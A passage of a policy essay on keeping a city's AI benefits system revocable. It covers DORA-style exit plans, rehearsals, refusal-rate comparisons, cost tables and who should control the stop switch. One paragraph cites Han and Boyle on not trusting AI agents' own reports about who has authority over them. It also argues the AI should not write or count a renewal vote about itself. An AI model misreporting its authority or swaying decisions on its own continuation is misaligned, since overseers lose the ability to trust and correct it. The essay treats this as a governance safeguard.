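Financial firms in the EU already have to plan for leaving their technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). It requires exit strategies for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A bank that rents an AI to approve loans would probably have to comply. According to Unified Compliance, firms must also document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Contracts must provide for a transition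 period in which the supplier keeps the service running.

DORA doesn't bind a city, but a council could copy these rules into its own contract. The transition period would be especially valuable because it would give the city time to hire caseworkers while claimants kept receiving their money.

The rules have not stopped banks from becoming more dependent on outside suppliers. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, and that a handful of companies provide them. Spending is only a rough measure of dependence, since a bank might spend a lot on services it could easily replace. DORA only began to apply in 2025.

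A rehearsal would show whether the city's plan works. The council could suspend the AI for one week a year and count the claims that caseworkers decide. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive and the standby team decides 600. A real withdrawal would then add 400 claims to the backlog every week until more staff arrived. If hiring and training them took eight weeks, 3,200 families would be waiting by then. The council could then keep a larger standby team or negotiate a longer transition period. The rehearsal should not harm claimants, so the AI could process the leftover claims once the week was over.

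### What evidence should people use?

The random tenth of claims that caseworkers decide would also help residents judge the AI. Because the two groups of claims are similar, a large difference in refusals would probably come from how the AI and the caseworkers decide. Suppose the AI refuses 20% of its claims and the caseworkers refuse 15% of theirs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time with 100 claims in each group, but about once in 300 times with 1,000 in each.

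A higher refusal rate doesn't prove that the AI is wrong, since it may be catching fraud that caseworkers miss. Someone should therefore investigate a sample of refusals from both groups and find out what happened to the families. The investigators should not see the AI's fraud scores, which could influence what they look for.

Collingridge worried about experts who were too close to the technology they judged. Genus and Stirling describe this as his "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. A city that relies on its supplier's analysts could make a similar mistake even if the analysts were honest. It would be safer to pay two independent groups to examine the same records, and to let claimants' organizations choose one of them.

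Han and Boyle likewise warn supervisors not to rely on AI agents' own reports about who has authority over them. In the city, the AI should not write the summary voters read before a renewal vote, answer their questions about it, or count the votes. Residents could still ask other chatbots for advice and check the answers against the caseworkers' results.

Many of these methods are already used in audits and medical trials. They cost little compared with running a benefits system, but the council has to start using them while it still has caseworkers.

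### What does readiness cost?

Suppose the city can keep its old office ready for 3 units a year, which pays for a small team, its software and the annual rehearsal. This lowers the exit cost from 180 units to 20. At 180, the right to withdraw was worth nothing.

The deployment is then worth 64 − 0.3 × 20 = 58 units before paying for readiness, using the earlier calculation of option value. Ten years of readiness cost 30 units, which leaves 28. The council pays the 30 units whether or not the AI fits.

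| | AI fits (70% chance) | AI does not fit (30% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council closes the old office | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Council keeps it ready | 70 | −70 | 28 |

Readiness is a kind of insurance. If the AI fits, the council spends 30 units on an office it never needed, which somebody will probably call a waste. If the AI doesn't fit, the office saves 130 units. Readiness is worth buying at up to 4.8 units a year, because 58 − 10 × 4.8 = 10. It also keeps leaving worthwhile for longer. With an exit cost of 20, the council would still benefit from leaving at the end of year 8, when it would avoid a loss of 40.

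Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, but Croy objects that nobody can measure its cost while a technology is new. If people can't predict what will go wrong, they can't know what it will cost to watch for problems, or whether the problems will be common or serious enough to justify the expense. Croy therefore argues that the advice to stay flexible is useless unless people can predict at least a little.

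This is a good objection to Collingridge's claim that prediction is hopeless, but the council doesn't need a precise forecast. If keeping the old office ready costs 3 units a year, it is worthwhile when the chance of a misfit is between about 19% and 50%. Below 19%, it costs more than it saves. Above 50%, the council should not deploy the AI even with the old office ready. If its other estimates are roughly right, the council can therefore decide knowing only that the chance is between a quarter and a half.

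Croy also suggests a more modest rule, that people should make sure some of the alternatives they develop are easy to correct, rather than every technology. Cities could apply this by sharing a standby office. If ten cities shared one, each would pay only 0.3 units a year. Sharing works better among cities with different AI systems, because cities that all used the same one might discover the same problem and need the office at once.

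### Would caution cost too much time?

Families who wait two months for housing money have a strong interest in a faster system, and a cautious council could make them wait longer. Croy points out that people may reasonably accept less flexibility when they face an urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS.

Starting with only some of the claims delays the first payment, which expiring permissions and standby offices don't do, but the delay matters less when leaving is easy. Suppose the city gives the AI half of the claims in the first year, can withdraw for free, and learns as fast as it would with all of them. Starting slowly then loses 5 units if the AI fits and saves 10 if it doesn't. The expected loss is 3.5 units and the expected saving is 3, so starting slowly is slightly worse. A council that pays for a good exit can therefore start faster.

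Delaying development also doesn't by itself make a deployment revocable. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay slows development but withdraws nothing that people already use. It might help people keep control of later deployments if they use the extra weeks to prepare.

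### What if rivals skip the expense?

A private insurer that pays to keep claims handlers on standby may lose customers to cheaper rivals before anyone learns whether the AI was a mistake. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle to control. As Genus and Stirling explain, competitors can become so committed to one vision of the future that they stop exploring alternatives and try only to reach it faster.

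A rule that binds every competitor removes most of this pressure. Under DORA, an EU bank cannot lawfully gain an advantage over other EU banks by having no exit plan. A similar rule for insurers' AI would raise insurers' costs a little, which customers would probably pay through higher premiums. It would not bind rivals in countries without the rule unless it also covered their sales to European customers.

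Competition is a weaker excuse for the city. Its main temptation is to dismiss the standby team in the next budget, which would save money immediately and do no visible harm until somebody wanted to withdraw. A council could make this harder by including the cost of readiness in the original price of the AI and requiring a public vote to cut that funding.

### Would the exit plan work?

Many exit plans might not work in practice. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports Copla's warning that a firm can have every legal right to end a service and still be unable to move its work elsewhere. Copla advises firms on compliance, so it benefits if they worry about this. But the ECB (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also said in its guide to outsourcing cloud services that it had found deficiencies in how banks outsource their technology.

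A plan that fails could be worse than no plan. Suppose the council pays 3 units a year for readiness, but the exit cost is still 180 when it tries to leave. The deployment is worth 10 − 30 = −20 units, so the city would have been better off never starting. A cheap plan that exists only on paper wastes less money, but it might still lead residents to approve an AI they would otherwise have refused.

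Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) advises banks to test whether their exit strategies are feasible and to have someone independent verify the results. Jones Day expects supervisors to ask for documents showing this in 2026. The city should also have its test checked independently, because the officials who wrote the plan have a reason to report that it works. The test should include surprises, such as starting on a day when the supplier's staff are unavailable.

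Even a careful rehearsal leaves some doubt about whether a plan would work, though it can more reliably expose a bad one. A week without the AI won't show whether caseworkers could cope for a year, and everyone knows that the AI is coming back.

### Who should hold the switch?

Whoever can stop an AI that people depend on can also threaten to stop it. A supplier could use the threat to demand a higher price, and a mayor could suspend payments in districts that voted for his opponent. A government that could recall any model might use that power against a company that had criticized it. Keeping a deployment revocable gives somebody this power, so the rules should specify who has it and what they may use it for.

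Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to restrict an AI from the right to restore it. An official could quickly impose a narrow restriction that the rules already allow, and others would review it afterward. Restarting the AI would require new evidence and someone else's approval. They think stopping should require less evidence than restarting. This seems right when people can take over the AI's work, but it is dangerous when stopping leaves families without money. In the city, a quick restriction might block the AI's refusals but let its approvals go through.

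Several bodies could also share control of the switch. Suppose a council, a court and a panel of claimants each have a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly trying to stop a good AI, and a 5% chance of failing to act against a bad one. If their mistakes are independent, the overall chance of each kind of mistake depends on how many of them must agree to stop the AI.

| Rule for stopping the AI | Good AI stopped wrongly | Bad AI left running |
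|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can stop it | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Two must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto over keeping the AI would let any group stop it, as in the first row, while a veto over stopping it would make the AI much harder to remove, as in the last row. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how to give them real influence. The city would have to settle this when it chose who sat on the claimants' panel.

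The best rule for who can stop the AI depends on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. If the old office is ready to take over, a wrongful stop means some extra work and a few late payments, so the city could let any of the three stop the AI. A mayor or supplier would also gain less by threatening to switch it off, because families would still get paid. If the caseworkers have gone, a wrongful stop could be a disaster, and the council would have good reason to require two or even all three to agree. That requirement would make the AI harder to stop, on top of the difficulty caused by losing the caseworkers.
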